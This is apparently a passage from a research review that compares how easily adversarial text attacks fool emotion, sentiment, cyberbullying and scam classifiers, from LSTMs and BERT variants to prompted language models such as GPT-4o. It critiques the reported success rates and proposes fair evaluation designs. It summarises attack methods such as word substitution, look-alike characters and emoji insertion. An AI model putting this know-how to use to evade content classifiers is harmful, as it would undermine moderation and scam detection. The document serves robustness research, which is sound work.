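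PWWS, by contrast, gains little from aiming for a specific label when it attacks DistilBERT. Its untargeted version succeeds on 91.8 per cent of texts. If those successes were spread evenly over the five wrong labels, it would hit a randomly chosen target on about 18 per cent of texts. Aiming for the target raises this only to 21.2 per cent. For the LSTM, aiming raises the rate from about 20 per cent, by the same calculation, to 32.6 per cent. These baselines are rough because some emotions are much closer than others, so real errors aren't spread evenly.

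The choice of target label matters for the same reason. Turning love into joy should be easier than turning sadness into joy, and the paper doesn't describe how the labels were chosen. If the targets were the same for both victim models, the comparison is still fair, but different targets would change the percentages.

Targeted attacks also change the text more. The average similarity to the original falls from 0.90 to 0.71 for RJA-MMR against DistilBERT, and from 0.89 to 0.65 against the LSTM. The most direct way to make a classifier answer "joy" is to add joyful words to the text, which may make "joy" the correct label. Human readers would be needed to determine how many of the targeted successes are of this kind.

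### Larger and smaller versions of BERT

DistilBERT and the LSTM differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes one more robust. In a better-controlled experiment, Ni and colleagues (2024) trained four small BERT models on the Emotion dataset with the same settings and attacked each one. The models come from a family that Turc and others released in 2019. The first two rows compare the sizes in Ni and colleagues' table with those in the original release.

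| | Tiny | Mini | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and vector width, as printed | 2, 128 | 2, 128 | 4, 512 | 4, 512 |
| Layers and vector width, as released | 2, 128 | 4, 256 | 4, 512 | 8, 512 |
| Attack success rate | 99.9% | 9.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Modification rate | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| Similarity to the original | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The 9.2 per cent for Mini is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps for 99.2. The paper's text reports a steady improvement with size, and Mini's other two figures fall between those of Tiny and Small, whereas 9.2 would make Mini by far the most robust of the four models. The printed sizes are also doubtful, because they make Mini identical to Tiny and Medium identical to Small, which would leave the differences within each pair unexplained.

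Excluding the doubtful entry, the attack success rate falls from 99.9 per cent for Tiny to 97.5 per cent for Medium, while the number of weights grows from about 4 million to 41 million. The attack therefore fails on about one more text in forty when the model is ten times larger.

The overall trend is clearly larger than sampling error, but the step from Small to Medium may not be. A rate of 99.9 per cent, rounded to one decimal place, implies at least 667 attacked texts, because even one failure among fewer would give 99.8 or less. If the researchers attacked 667 texts per model, the difference between Tiny and Medium has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the 0.9-point difference between Small and Medium has a margin of about 1.5 points. With about 1,940 texts per model, roughly the number a 97 per cent accurate classifier would get right in the full test set, the margin for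 Small and Medium would still be about 0.9 points.

The modification rates follow the same pattern as the success rates, with larger models taking slightly more effort to fool. In a 19-word tweet, 5.7 per cent is about 1.1 words and 7.0 per cent is about 1.3. Leaving out failed attacks hardly affects these averages, because so few attacks on Tiny, Small and Medium failed. Most attacks on Medium still needed to change only one or two words.

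The paper doesn't report the four models' accuracy before the attack. Tiny probably labels fewer tweets correctly to begin with, so the gap in accuracy under attack could differ a little from the gap in success rates. The paper also describes the attack used only as its "proposed attack methods", which could mean RJA or RJA-MMR. The modification rates suggest RJA-MMR, which changed 7.1 per cent of the words when it attacked DistilBERT. If so, its 97.3 per cent success rate against DistilBERT extends the series to a model with about 66 million weights.

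### Texts made for the other victim

A transfer attack could show whether the two victims share their weaknesses. In both papers, Ni and colleagues test the texts that fooled DistilBERT on the LSTM, and vice versa. Each paper reports that its own attack transfers best. The results are in bar charts, and the only number in the text is in Ni and colleagues (2024), where RJA-MMR keeps a success rate of more than 80 per cent after transfer. That number isn't broken down by direction, so it doesn't show which victim is easier to fool with texts made for the other.

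A transfer rate above 80 per cent would be remarkably high if every altered text still expressed its original emotion. DistilBERT and the LSTM process text differently, so a quirk of the first should affect the second only some of the time. But if an attack turns a joyful tweet into a gloomy one, any competent classifier will stop predicting joy, whichever model the attacker used. Strong transfer may therefore reflect shared weaknesses or changes in the emotion itself. To find out which, a researcher would have to repeat the transfer test using only altered texts that readers still give the original label.

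### Time per text

Every attack in Ni and colleagues (2024) finished sooner against the LSTM than against DistilBERT. TextFooler, for example, took 28.1 seconds per tweet against the LSTM and 40.5 against DistilBERT. The LSTM processes each query faster, and attacks may also need fewer queries to change its prediction, but the papers don't report query counts.

The attack times are more useful for planning a repeat of the comparison than for measuring robustness. On the same hardware, attacking DistilBERT on 1,000 tweets would take about 12 minutes with PWWS and more than eight days with BERT-Attack. This encourages small samples for the slow attacks, but those are often the attacks where the victim models have similar results and a large sample is most needed.

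Against DistilBERT, RJA-MMR was surprisingly faster than RJA alone (56.2 versus 66.9 seconds per tweet), although MMR adds two steps to every round. Needing fewer rounds could explain the difference, but the paper doesn't mention this.

### Emojis on GoEmotions

Zhang adds one sequence of emojis or typed emoticons before a comment and another after it, without changing the comment's words. To produce these sequences, Zhang trained a text generator first on which emojis go with which sentiment, and then by trial and error on which sequences change a classifier's answer. A separate sentiment model checks that the emojis express the same feeling as the comment. The attack tries the generator's best 1, 3, 15 or 30 suggestions, and this number serves as the query budget.

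| Suggestions allowed | BERT | RoBERTa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 79.5% | 6 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 90.3% | 12 |
| 15 | 82.6% | 95.2% | 13 |
| 30 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 9 |

RoBERTa is easier to fool than BERT at every budget, both on GoEmotions and on the study's second dataset, a collection of tweets with associated emojis. The choice of budget matters more to this comparison on the tweets. With one suggestion, the attack succeeds on 40.5 per cent of tweets against BERT and 71.5 per cent against RoBERTa, a gap of 31 points. With 30 suggestions, the rates are 90.6 and 95.0 per cent, a gap of about 4 points.

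Zhang reports an average of one query per text for the smallest budget. That average leaves out any queries the generator used while learning, which an attacker would have to make once, before attacking the first text. Zhang also reports a modification rate of zero, because the measure doesn't count insertions that aren't words.

The large language models in the study date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. With 30 suggestions on GoEmotions, the attack changed Qwen2.5-7B's answers on 92.7 per cent of comments, Llama 3 8B's on 85.7, Gemini-Exp-1206's on 83.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 82.3 and GPT-4o's on 79.0. BERT's 87.5 per cent is within this range, so in these results a much larger model was not necessarily harder to fool.

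It is unclear how much of this is adversarial weakness. Zhang counts an attack as successful whenever the answers with and without the emojis differ, and doesn't report clean accuracy. On GoEmotions, the victim model's first answer is often wrong, and a change from one wrong emotion to another would still count as a success. The study also doesn't explain how it handled comments with several labels.

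Prompted language models may also label the same comment differently on a second run. Several of the 28 labels are close in meaning, so a comment's label could change from joy to excitement without any attack. Zhang reports no run that repeats the original comments or uses randomly chosen emojis of the right sentiment. Either would show how many of the label changes are due to the trained generator.

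The emojis can also change a comment's emotion. A laughing face has the same sentiment as a joyful comment, but it may turn joy into amusement, a separate label in GoEmotions. The consistency check can't detect this if it distinguishes only broad sentiments, and no human checked the results.

Small differences between the language models' success rates mean little. The study gives no sample size, but all its rates for GPT-4o are whole percentages, which would fit a sample of 100 texts. With 100 texts, GPT-4o's 79 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way, wide enough to include the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and Llama.

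## Evidence from similar tasks and explanations for the differences

Researchers have compared more kinds of classifiers for detecting sentiment, abuse and scams than for detecting emotions. Most of the texts are about as short as the tweets in the Emotion dataset, but nearly all the tasks have only two classes. The results help test whether pretrained transformers such as DistilBERT are generally harder to fool than small networks such as the LSTM, and offer some clues about why.

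### Word-based models against transformers

In *BeamAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and Wu (2023) tested six word-level attacks on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, using 1,000 texts. Their own attack takes substitute words from both word embeddings and BERT, and keeps the ten best partial solutions at each step. The table gives success rates (%) on film-review sentences.

| Attack | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
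|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 98.6 | 97.9 | 81.5 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 98.9 | 90.5 |
| BAE | 98.0 | 98.2 | 90.6 |
| Particle swarm | 96.2 | 95.3 | 92.5 |
| BeamAttack | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| BERT-Attack | 83.3 | 84.1 | 88.4 |

BERT is harder to fool than the other two models under five of the six attacks, by 2 to 17 points. Under BERT-Attack it is the easiest to fool, and its 5-point gap to the convolutional network is larger than the sampling error of about 3 points. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT, which does not by itself explain the reversal, because BAE does the same and BERT is still harder to fool under it. BERT was also harder to fool when BERT-Attack was used on the long IMDB reviews, where the attack succeeded on 88.7 per cent of texts against BERT and 99.8 per cent against the other two models.

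In *Analyzing Adversarial Strategies and Countermeasures for Cyberbullying Detection*, Juarez, Abdukhamidov and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models on posts from Instagram, Twitter and Vine. The models include CyberBERT, a version of BERT fine-tuned to detect bullying; a GRU, which is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM; and XGBoost and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The word-level attack resembles TextFooler, and the character-level attack substitutes look-alike characters from other alphabets. The table shows some of the results on tweets, which average 13 words.

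| Model and input | Clean F1 | Word-level success | Character-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, word embeddings | 0.50 | 87% | 42% |
| LSTM, word embeddings | 0.50 | 59% | – |
| XGBoost, words | 0.76 | 38% | 19% |
| XGBoost, short runs of characters | 0.73 | 61% | 35% |
| XGBoost, word pairs | 0.26 | 11% | 7% |
| Random forest, words | 0.44 | 28% | 19% |
| CyberBERT | 0.75 | 15% | 10% |

CyberBERT is much harder to fool than XGBoost with words as input. This is the fairest comparison because their scores on unaltered tweets are nearly equal. XGBoost with word pairs appears even harder to fool, but it detects only 16 per cent of the bullying tweets. A classifier that labels almost every tweet "not bullying" is hard to fool because its output depends little on the text.

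Juarez and colleagues report no character-level result for the LSTM. They considered the attack inapplicable because every misspelt word fell outside the model's vocabulary. The missing result does not show that the LSTM is robust, since losing a word can also change a prediction. The highest character-level rate in their results is 49 per cent, for a classifier that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours in the training data, but the abstract gives a maximum of 44 per cent.

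On Instagram, the word-level attack succeeded on only 1 to 4 per cent of texts against random forests, compared with 12 per cent against CyberBERT. These texts combine many comments and average about 590 words, so changing a few words hardly alters the word counts that a random forest uses. CyberBERT reads only the first 30 tokens, which makes its result hard to compare with the others. Neither problem matters much for tweets, which are short.

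*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors of scam text messages in English and Swahili. The table shows the share of its clean F1 that each model lost at the highest of three attack strengths. "CNN+BiLSTM" combines a convolutional and a recurrent network, while mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa are multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

| Model | Look-alike characters and misspellings | Altered spacing and punctuation | Words swapped between languages |
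|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| XGBoost | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| mBERT | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The two groups of models faced different attacks. For the first three, a language model altered the messages without regard to which model was being attacked. For the transformers, the researchers altered only the tokens that received the most attention, because in preliminary tests the untargeted changes had lowered their F1 by less than 3 per cent. The comparison therefore probably understates the transformers' advantage.

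The size of that advantage is less certain. Chiuseni and colleagues report a significant difference between the groups, but their test treats 15 model-attack combinations as independent, although they come from five models and about 71 scam messages. Their attacks also did not search for changes that fool a particular model. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, applied a fixed series of character swaps, extra spaces and a friendly closing phrase to a few spam messages, and DistilBERT still labelled all of them spam. Attacks that search for a weakness fool the same architecture on most texts in the Emotion dataset, so withstanding preset changes is a much weaker form of robustness.

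### The order among BERT's relatives

Comparisons between transformers give far less consistent results. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) tested five transformers on film-review sentences with three attacks: BERT-Attack, one that takes replacements from a fixed checklist, and the typing-error attack of Pruthi and others. The figures are the percentages of texts each model mislabelled under each attack.

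| Model | BERT-Attack | Checklist | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| RoBERTa | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| DistilBERT | 100 | 30 | 50 |
| ALBERT | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| XLNet | 100 | 10 | 90 |

ALBERT and XLNet are the hardest models to fool with the checklist and the easiest to fool with typing errors. However, all 15 rates are multiples of ten, which would fit a sample of only ten texts per test, though Vitorino and colleagues don't give the sample size. With ten texts each, even a gap as large as that between 50 and 90 per cent would arise by chance about one time in seven if the two models were equally vulnerable. The rates may also include texts that the models mislabelled before the attack.

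Turbal and colleagues tested much larger samples of three kinds of biased text, and whether BERT or RoBERTa was fooled more often depended on the dataset. TextFooler succeeded more often against RoBERTa on gender bias (68% versus 62%), but more often against BERT on political bias (58% versus 45%) and hate speech (56% versus 50%).

The order changes most in Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, which tests five BERT-type models fine-tuned to label Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Arabic diacritics are optional marks that indicate vowels. The table gives accuracy (%) before and under attack.

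| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CaMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Added diacritics | 2 | 94 | 15 | 45 | 65 |
| Similar-looking letters | 0 | 86 | 17 | 48 | 73 |
| Dialect spellings | 91 | 97 | 64 | 65 | 80 |
| Replaced conjunctions | 36 | 97.5 | 73.5 | 83 | 55 |
| Words suggested by AraBERT | 81 | 60 | 70.7 | 47.8 | 50 |
| Paraphrases | 14 | 14 | 22 | 28 | 11 |

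Four of the five models rank last under at least one attack. AraBERT loses almost all its performance under the diacritics attack. It does best when AraBERT itself generates the replacement words, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for BERT under BERT-Attack. An attack that generates words with the same model it targets can apparently look unusually strong or weak.

Alajmi and colleagues don't give the number of texts per attack. The accuracies they report for two character-level attacks after further training are all multiples of 1/115, which suggests a sample of about 115 texts and a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. The gaps for diacritics are far larger, but they may not carry over to other languages, and a filter that removes diacritics would undo the attack completely.

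### Prompted language models

There is little good evidence on how fine-tuned classifiers compare with prompted language models. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025), in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, report attack success rates of 94 per cent for BERT under TextFooler and 0 per cent for both RoBERTa and Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions. They conclude that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 are highly resilient.

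The experiment can't support that conclusion, partly because a model that gives the same answer to every text would also have an attack success rate of 0 per cent. BERT labelled only 48 of 100 film-review extracts correctly before the attack, no better than guessing between two classes, so it had probably not learned the task. All seven attacks on RoBERTa failed, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 41 per cent. Gidatkar and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on a question-answering dataset and with a different attack from the one they used on Flan-T5, whose accuracy before the attack was just 35 per cent.

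*SEP-Attack* (2026) tests a transfer attack on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, and on the language models Mistral and GPT-3.5. It reports improvements over earlier attacks on both groups of models, but the size of those improvements doesn't show which group is easier to fool. Zhang's emoji experiment on GoEmotions is a more direct comparison, although it lacks a control run.

### Pretraining

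Pretraining is the most common explanation for BERT's advantage over small networks. It exposes a network to most words in many contexts, so the network can give "glad" and "delighted" similar internal vectors even if one of them is rare in the labelled data. Replacing one with the other should then change the output less. A small network has to learn many of these similarities from the labelled texts.

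The comparisons above fit this explanation, and so does a result on clean texts. Przybyła and colleagues found that BERT beat a BiLSTM by the widest margin on their smallest dataset and by the narrowest on their largest, as expected if pretraining makes up for a shortage of training examples. But BERT also differs from the small networks in its size, subword tokens and attention, and none of the studies here varies only pretraining.

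More pretraining doesn't reliably help either. RoBERTa was pretrained for longer than BERT and on more text, yet it was easier to fool on gender bias. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that the kind of text matters, and that MARBERT handles unusual spellings well because its pretraining data included dialect and tweets in mixed scripts. This explanation is a conjecture, and CaMeLBERT, whose pretraining also included dialect, did worst of the five models on dialect spellings.

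A researcher could isolate the effect of pretraining by training the same transformer twice on the same labelled data with the same tokenizer, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. The version without pretraining would probably be less accurate on unaltered texts, so she would compare attack success rates only on the texts that both versions label correctly.

### Model size

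A larger network might combine more clues from a text and depend less on any one word. In the size test on the Emotion dataset, the larger versions of BERT were slightly harder to fool. Turbal and colleagues tested the effect of size more broadly. The table shows their attack success rates, averaged over TextFooler, A2T and the three datasets. In the "direct" column, the models were trained only on 600 texts from the target task. In the last column, they were first trained on 12,000 texts about another kind of bias.

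| Model | Weights, millions | Success, direct | Success after another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 762 | 44.2% | 44.8% |

With direct training, model size has no consistent effect. According to the paper's text, the attack success rate fell with size for BERT, but its table shows that BERT-large was easier to fool than the smaller BERT model. Three models with 1.5 to 2.7 billion weights had even higher average success rates, from 49 to 56 per cent. The researchers trained those three with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and adjusts a small number of added ones, so the training method could be the cause.

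A clean test would compare models of several sizes from one family, with the same pretraining data and fine-tuning method. It would also repeat the fine-tuning several times at each size, because two runs of the same model can differ by a few points, and most of the gaps in the table are no larger than that.

### Fine-tuning history

The last column of the table above suggests that training on a related task first has a stronger influence. It raised the average success rate for all seven models, by 6 to 8 points for BERT and RoBERTa and by less for the larger versions. In one notable case, BERT's clean accuracy on gender bias was 76.8 per cent with direct training and 76.5 per cent after training on political bias, but TextFooler's success rate rose from 62 to 77 per cent. That 15-point rise, with no change in architecture and almost none in clean accuracy, is larger than any gap between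 BERT and RoBERTa under TextFooler with direct training.

Turbal and colleagues suggest that the model may learn shortcuts or false associations from the first task that survive the second round of training, or that the first task may overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining. They did not test these mechanisms. The extra training might also raise the attacks' success rate regardless of the texts' subject. Training a control group first on 12,000 more texts from the target task would show whether the change of subject matters.

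Training on altered texts has the opposite effect. Alajmi and colleagues trained their five models further on texts from their own attacks. Under attacks using words suggested by AraBERT, the models' accuracy ranged from 48 to 81 per cent before this training and from 71 to 87 per cent after it. The gap between the best and worst model halved, although their architectures stayed the same. Two ready-made emotion classifiers that someone downloads may therefore differ as much in their training as in their design.

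### Distillation

DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so it might inherit BERT's mistakes as well as its accuracy, and having fewer layers might make it easier to fool. Vitorino and colleagues made the only direct comparison here, and they found the same error rate for both models under two of the three attacks. BERT-Attack needed an average of 105 queries to fool DistilBERT and 135 to fool BERT, changing about three words in each case. This suggests that DistilBERT may be slightly easier to fool, but the evidence is weak because the samples may contain only ten texts.

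The two possible effects need separate tests. Comparing full BERT with a six-layer BERT trained on ordinary text without a teacher would show the effect of having fewer layers. Comparing that six-layer model with DistilBERT would then show what learning from BERT's outputs adds. If DistilBERT inherits BERT's mistakes, texts made to fool BERT should also fool DistilBERT more often than they fool the other six-layer model.

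### Words, subwords and characters

A misspelling removes a word from a word-based model's input but leaves a subword model with fragments of it, which may explain why character-level attacks affect transformers less. Chiuseni and colleagues give this explanation for their results but didn't test it. Their table contains some evidence that tokenisation isn't the full explanation. CNN+BiLSTM works with whole words, as the random forest does, but misspellings and look-alike characters lowered its performance about half as much. In the Arabic study, the accuracy of subword models ranged from 2 to 94 per cent under the same kind of attack.

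The choice of subword tokenizer may matter too. ALBERT and XLNet, the models most vulnerable to typing errors in the study by Vitorino and colleagues, both use the SentencePiece tokenizer, whereas BERT and DistilBERT use WordPiece. Similarly, altered characters in scam messages affected XLM-RoBERTa, which uses SentencePiece, more than mBERT, which uses WordPiece. But XLM-T, a version of XLM-RoBERTa adapted to tweets, was less affected by diacritics than mBERT. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only a pattern worth testing.

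On the tweets of Juarez and colleagues, switching XGBoost's input from words to runs of characters raised the attack success rate from 38 to 61 per cent for word-level attacks and from 19 to 35 per cent for character-level ones. The comparison is fairly clean, since XGBoost had almost the same F1 on unattacked tweets with either input. The increase is somewhat surprising, because a misspelt word still shares most of its character runs with the original. It may occur because replacing one character alters every run that contains it. A neural network that reads characters could behave differently. The decisive experiment would be to pretrain one transformer architecture three times on the same text, with word, subword and character input.

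### Embedding dimension

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained ten LSTM classifiers, each with a different word-embedding dimension, from 100 to 1,100. They attacked each one with a version of TextFooler and tested the altered texts on the other nine. On altered IMDB reviews, accuracy was 22 to 33 per cent for the attacked model and 68 to 86 per cent for the others. They conclude that an attack works well only on models with the same embedding dimension as the attacked model.

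The experiment can't separate the effect of sharing a dimension from the effect of being the same model. Altered texts usually work best on the model the attacker used, because the search stops as soon as that model's answer changes. To separate the two effects, Chattopadhyay and colleagues would have needed a second model with, say, 300-number vectors, trained from a different random start. If texts made for the first 300-number model fooled the second no more often than they fooled models with other dimensions, dimension would not be the cause.

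Their results on tweets show a different pattern, which they don't discuss. The attack's success rate, calculated here as each model's loss of accuracy divided by its clean accuracy, falls at every step from 28 per cent with 100-number vectors to 18 per cent with 1,100-number vectors. The rate shows no such decline on IMDB. Longer vectors may therefore make an LSTM harder to fool on short texts, but the effect needs to be replicated because it comes from one dataset and one trained model per length.

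### Reliance on single keywords

A classifier that depends on one word per text is easy to attack. Emotion classifiers may be vulnerable in this way because words such as "thanks" and "love" strongly predict a label. When Chiuseni and colleagues swapped key phrases between English and Swahili, the random forest lost 70 per cent of its F1, which they attribute to its dependence on trigger words in one language. XGBoost used the same kind of word counts but lost only 25 per cent, so the keywords in the input don't fully determine how much a model relies on them.

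AraBERT is a clearer counterexample. Replacing conjunctions with similar ones reduced its accuracy from 94 to 36 per cent, although words such as "and" or "who" express no sentiment. Alajmi and colleagues think AraBERT relies on conjunctions to relate the parts of a sentence, but they didn't test this either. Whatever the reason, removing a model's dependence on emotion words would not protect it from this kind of attack.

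Researchers can measure how much a model relies on keywords with the importance scores that attacks already compute. For each text, they can divide the highest word score by the sum of all positive scores to get the top word's share. If keyword reliance explains why an LSTM is easier to fool than BERT, the LSTM's shares should be higher, and the gap in attack success rates should shrink among texts where both models have similar shares. Researchers could also train a second copy of each model with the strongest emotion words hidden in half of the training texts, then check whether attacks succeed less often against it than against the original.

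### From two classes to many emotions

Pretrained transformers are harder to fool than small networks with word vectors on film reviews, bullying tweets and scam messages, and in most of the results on the Emotion dataset. This is the pattern most likely to hold for other emotion data. The ranking of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet is not stable enough to generalize. For example, Asthana and colleagues found XLNet slightly harder to fool than BERT and RoBERTa over many attacks, but XLNet did worst of five models on typing errors.

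Even the more stable pattern depends on how the extra labels divide the emotions. Suppose a classifier gives a tweet a probability of 0.48 for joy, 0.44 for love and 0.08 for all negative emotions combined. If the labels were only positive and negative, the positive class would have 0.92, and an attacker would have to move more than 0.42 to the negative class to change the prediction. With separate emotions, moving just over 0.02 from joy to love is enough. A transformer that separates positive from negative very confidently could lose its advantage over an LSTM if both are equally unsure about related emotions.

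A researcher can test whether results from sentiment data carry over to emotion data by attacking the same models twice on the Emotion dataset. In the first run, an attack succeeds if it causes the model to predict any wrong emotion. In the second, joy and love form one class and sadness, anger and fear form another, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction from one class to the other. She would leave out surprise because it can be positive or negative. If the models' order and the gaps between them are similar in both runs, results from sentiment data are a reasonable guide.

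The texts and victim models must also be comparable. Random forests looked strong on long Instagram threads but not on tweets. Weak classifiers can resist attacks by ignoring the text, which is a serious problem for GoEmotions because a model may rarely predict the small classes. The amount of training data also matters. Turbal and colleagues used 600 labelled texts for the target task, while the Emotion dataset has 16,000. If pretraining helps mainly by making up for missing examples, it should help less on Emotion.

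Finally, for a fair comparison, successful attacks have to preserve the text's true label about equally often for each model. In an example from Juarez and colleagues, the attack replaced a vulgar insult with "controversial" and the detector stopped classifying the tweet as bullying, which may well have been correct for the altered text.

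## How to set up a fair comparison

A comparison of two classifiers is fair if they differ only in the factor under study. A researcher who downloads a fine-tuned BERT and trains an LSTM herself can find out which model is easier to fool, but she can't attribute the difference to the architecture.

### Data and training

**Data split.** The researcher should train all victim models on the same texts and choose their settings using the same validation texts. This is hard to guarantee for a downloaded emotion classifier. If its developer trained it on the full release of the Emotion dataset, its training data may include the test tweets and their labels, and it could look robust because it has memorised them.

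People retweet and copy quotations, so a test tweet may have a near-copy in the training set. Large models memorise more easily and would gain more from these copies. The researcher can remove every training text that matches a test text apart from case and punctuation, or that differs from it by only a word or two.

Each model under attack should get the same number of trial settings, and the setting with the highest accuracy on clean validation data should be kept. In their benchmark of defences, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) try three learning rates for each model and keep the best. The models must also be trained with the same method. On the SST-2 film-review sentences, BERT and RoBERTa with ordinary training keep accuracies of 6.6 and 7.8 per cent under TextFooler. With the benchmark's own training method, BERT keeps 43.3 per cent, and its clean accuracy is almost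 unchanged. Changing the training method can therefore affect accuracy under attack about thirty times as much as switching between these two models.

**Training seeds.** The seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the training texts. Suppose an attack succeeds on 78, 81 and 84 per cent of texts against three copies of one model trained with different seeds. Testing only one copy would not reveal this variation. The mean of the three is 81 per cent, but with so few values its 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 7.5 points either way. With ten seeds and the same spread, it would extend about 2 points.

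All the models under attack should receive text cleaned in the same way, and none should truncate a text that another processes in full. For example, the uncased version of BERT strips accents before tokenizing, but RoBERTa does not. An attack that replaces "e" with "é" would therefore have no effect on uncased BERT, for reasons unrelated to its architecture.

**Confidence.** *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that victim models with extremely high or low confidence can look robust because the attack can't identify which edits help. Rounding is one possible cause. Suppose the correct emotion's logit is 20 above the second-highest and much further above the rest. Its probability then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Deleting an important word might cut the lead to 18, but the stored probability is still 1, so the attack gives the word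 an importance score of zero.

A remedy is to divide all of a victim's scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This never changes which label scores highest, so clean accuracy stays the same. Before any attack, the researcher picks each victim's temperature on validation texts so that, for example, predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

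### The attack

Two implementations of the same attack can have very different success rates. Asthana and colleagues ran TextBugger from two libraries, and it succeeded on 79 per cent of IMDB reviews in one version and 57 per cent in the other. Morris and colleagues list a published success rate of 48.3 per cent for BAE against BERT on film-review sentences, but got 61.5 per cent with their own version. If a table combines an LSTM figure from one paper with a BERT figure from another, a gap of this size may not reflect any difference between the classifiers.

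**Constraints.** *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) ran the same search against BERT with different sources of substitute words. The attack succeeded on 21 per cent of texts when the substitutes were neighbours in word embeddings, and on 81 per cent when they came from HowNet. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) therefore sets the same limits for all attacks on the number of synonyms per word, the share of words changed and the number of queries.

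**Query budget.** Attacks should be limited by number of queries, with the same limit for every victim, and the number used on each text should be recorded. *Searching for a Search Method* also found that the most effective search depends on both the budget and the victim, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another.

**Model access.** If an attack uses gradients from one classifier and probabilities from another, the results partly reflect the difference between two attacks. The attack should use only the information available from every classifier being compared.

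### Which texts to attack

A researcher can attack only the texts that every victim model labels correctly, or attack each model on all the texts that it labels correctly. The first method shows which model is easier to fool on the same texts. The second, which Asthana and colleagues use, measures how many of each model's correct answers an attacker could turn into errors.

A drawback of common texts is that the weakest victim largely determines which ones remain, so adding one poor classifier to the study changes every model's results. The number of common texts can also fall quickly as models are added. If 15 models each labelled 90 per cent of the texts correctly and their errors were independent, only 21 per cent of the texts would be common to all. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult texts, so the overlap is larger, but researchers should measure it before deciding how many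 texts to draw.

She does not have to choose in advance. If she attacks each victim on every text it labels correctly, those texts will include the common ones, and she can calculate both rates from the same runs.

### Attacks related to their victims

BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT to generate substitutes, which may affect their results when the victim classifier is also BERT. The success rates below come from the accuracies Garg and Ramakrishnan report for the word-replacement version of BAE on film-review sentences.

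| Victim | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 68.6% | 70.2% |
| Convolutional network | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| BERT | 64.0% | 48.3% |

TextFooler and BAE are about equally strong against the LSTM and the convolutional network, but BAE is 16 points weaker than TextFooler against BERT. The gap between the LSTM and BERT is therefore 5 points under TextFooler and 22 under BAE. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that the model that generates BAE's replacement words and the BERT classifier under attack had the same parameters before fine-tuning, so the replacements may hardly change the classifier's internal representation of the text.

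That explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't fit the film-review results of Zhu and colleagues, in which BERT-Attack fooled BERT more often than the LSTM. Vocabulary could also play a part. Many of the replacements BERT generates are single tokens in its own vocabulary, but some may be missing from an LSTM's word list. Substituting one of those missing words would have the same effect on the LSTM as deleting the original word.

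Word embeddings can create the same problem. Morris and colleagues say the LSTMs in the BAE paper started from counter-fitted embeddings. They expected their own LSTMs, which used ordinary embeddings, to be easier to fool with synonyms from the counter-fitted set. TextFooler picks its synonyms from that set, so an LSTM that starts from the same embeddings has an advantage against it.

A researcher can measure the effect by using each of two models in both roles. For example, BAE could take its words from either BERT or RoBERTa, with everything else unchanged.

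| Source of the words | Success against BERT | Success against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | 62% |
| RoBERTa | 64% | 55% |

BERT looks 12 points harder to fool than RoBERTa when BERT supplies the replacement words, but 9 points easier when RoBERTa supplies them. Averaged over both sources, the attack success rates are 57 per cent for BERT and 58.5 per cent for RoBERTa, so nearly all of the apparent difference came from whether the attack and the victim used the same model. If BERT were simply the tougher model, it would have the lower rate in both rows. Without a test that uses both sources, it is safer to leave BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE out of a comparison that includes BERT or RoBERTa.

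### Fresh attacks or a fixed set of texts

So far, each classifier has been attacked separately, using a search for its own weaknesses. The alternative is to make one set of altered texts and test every classifier on it.

The best argument for running fresh attacks on each model is that a fixed set of adversarial texts can miss many of its weaknesses. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked an LSTM and two sizes of BERT on IMDB reviews, then tested each model on the texts made for the others.

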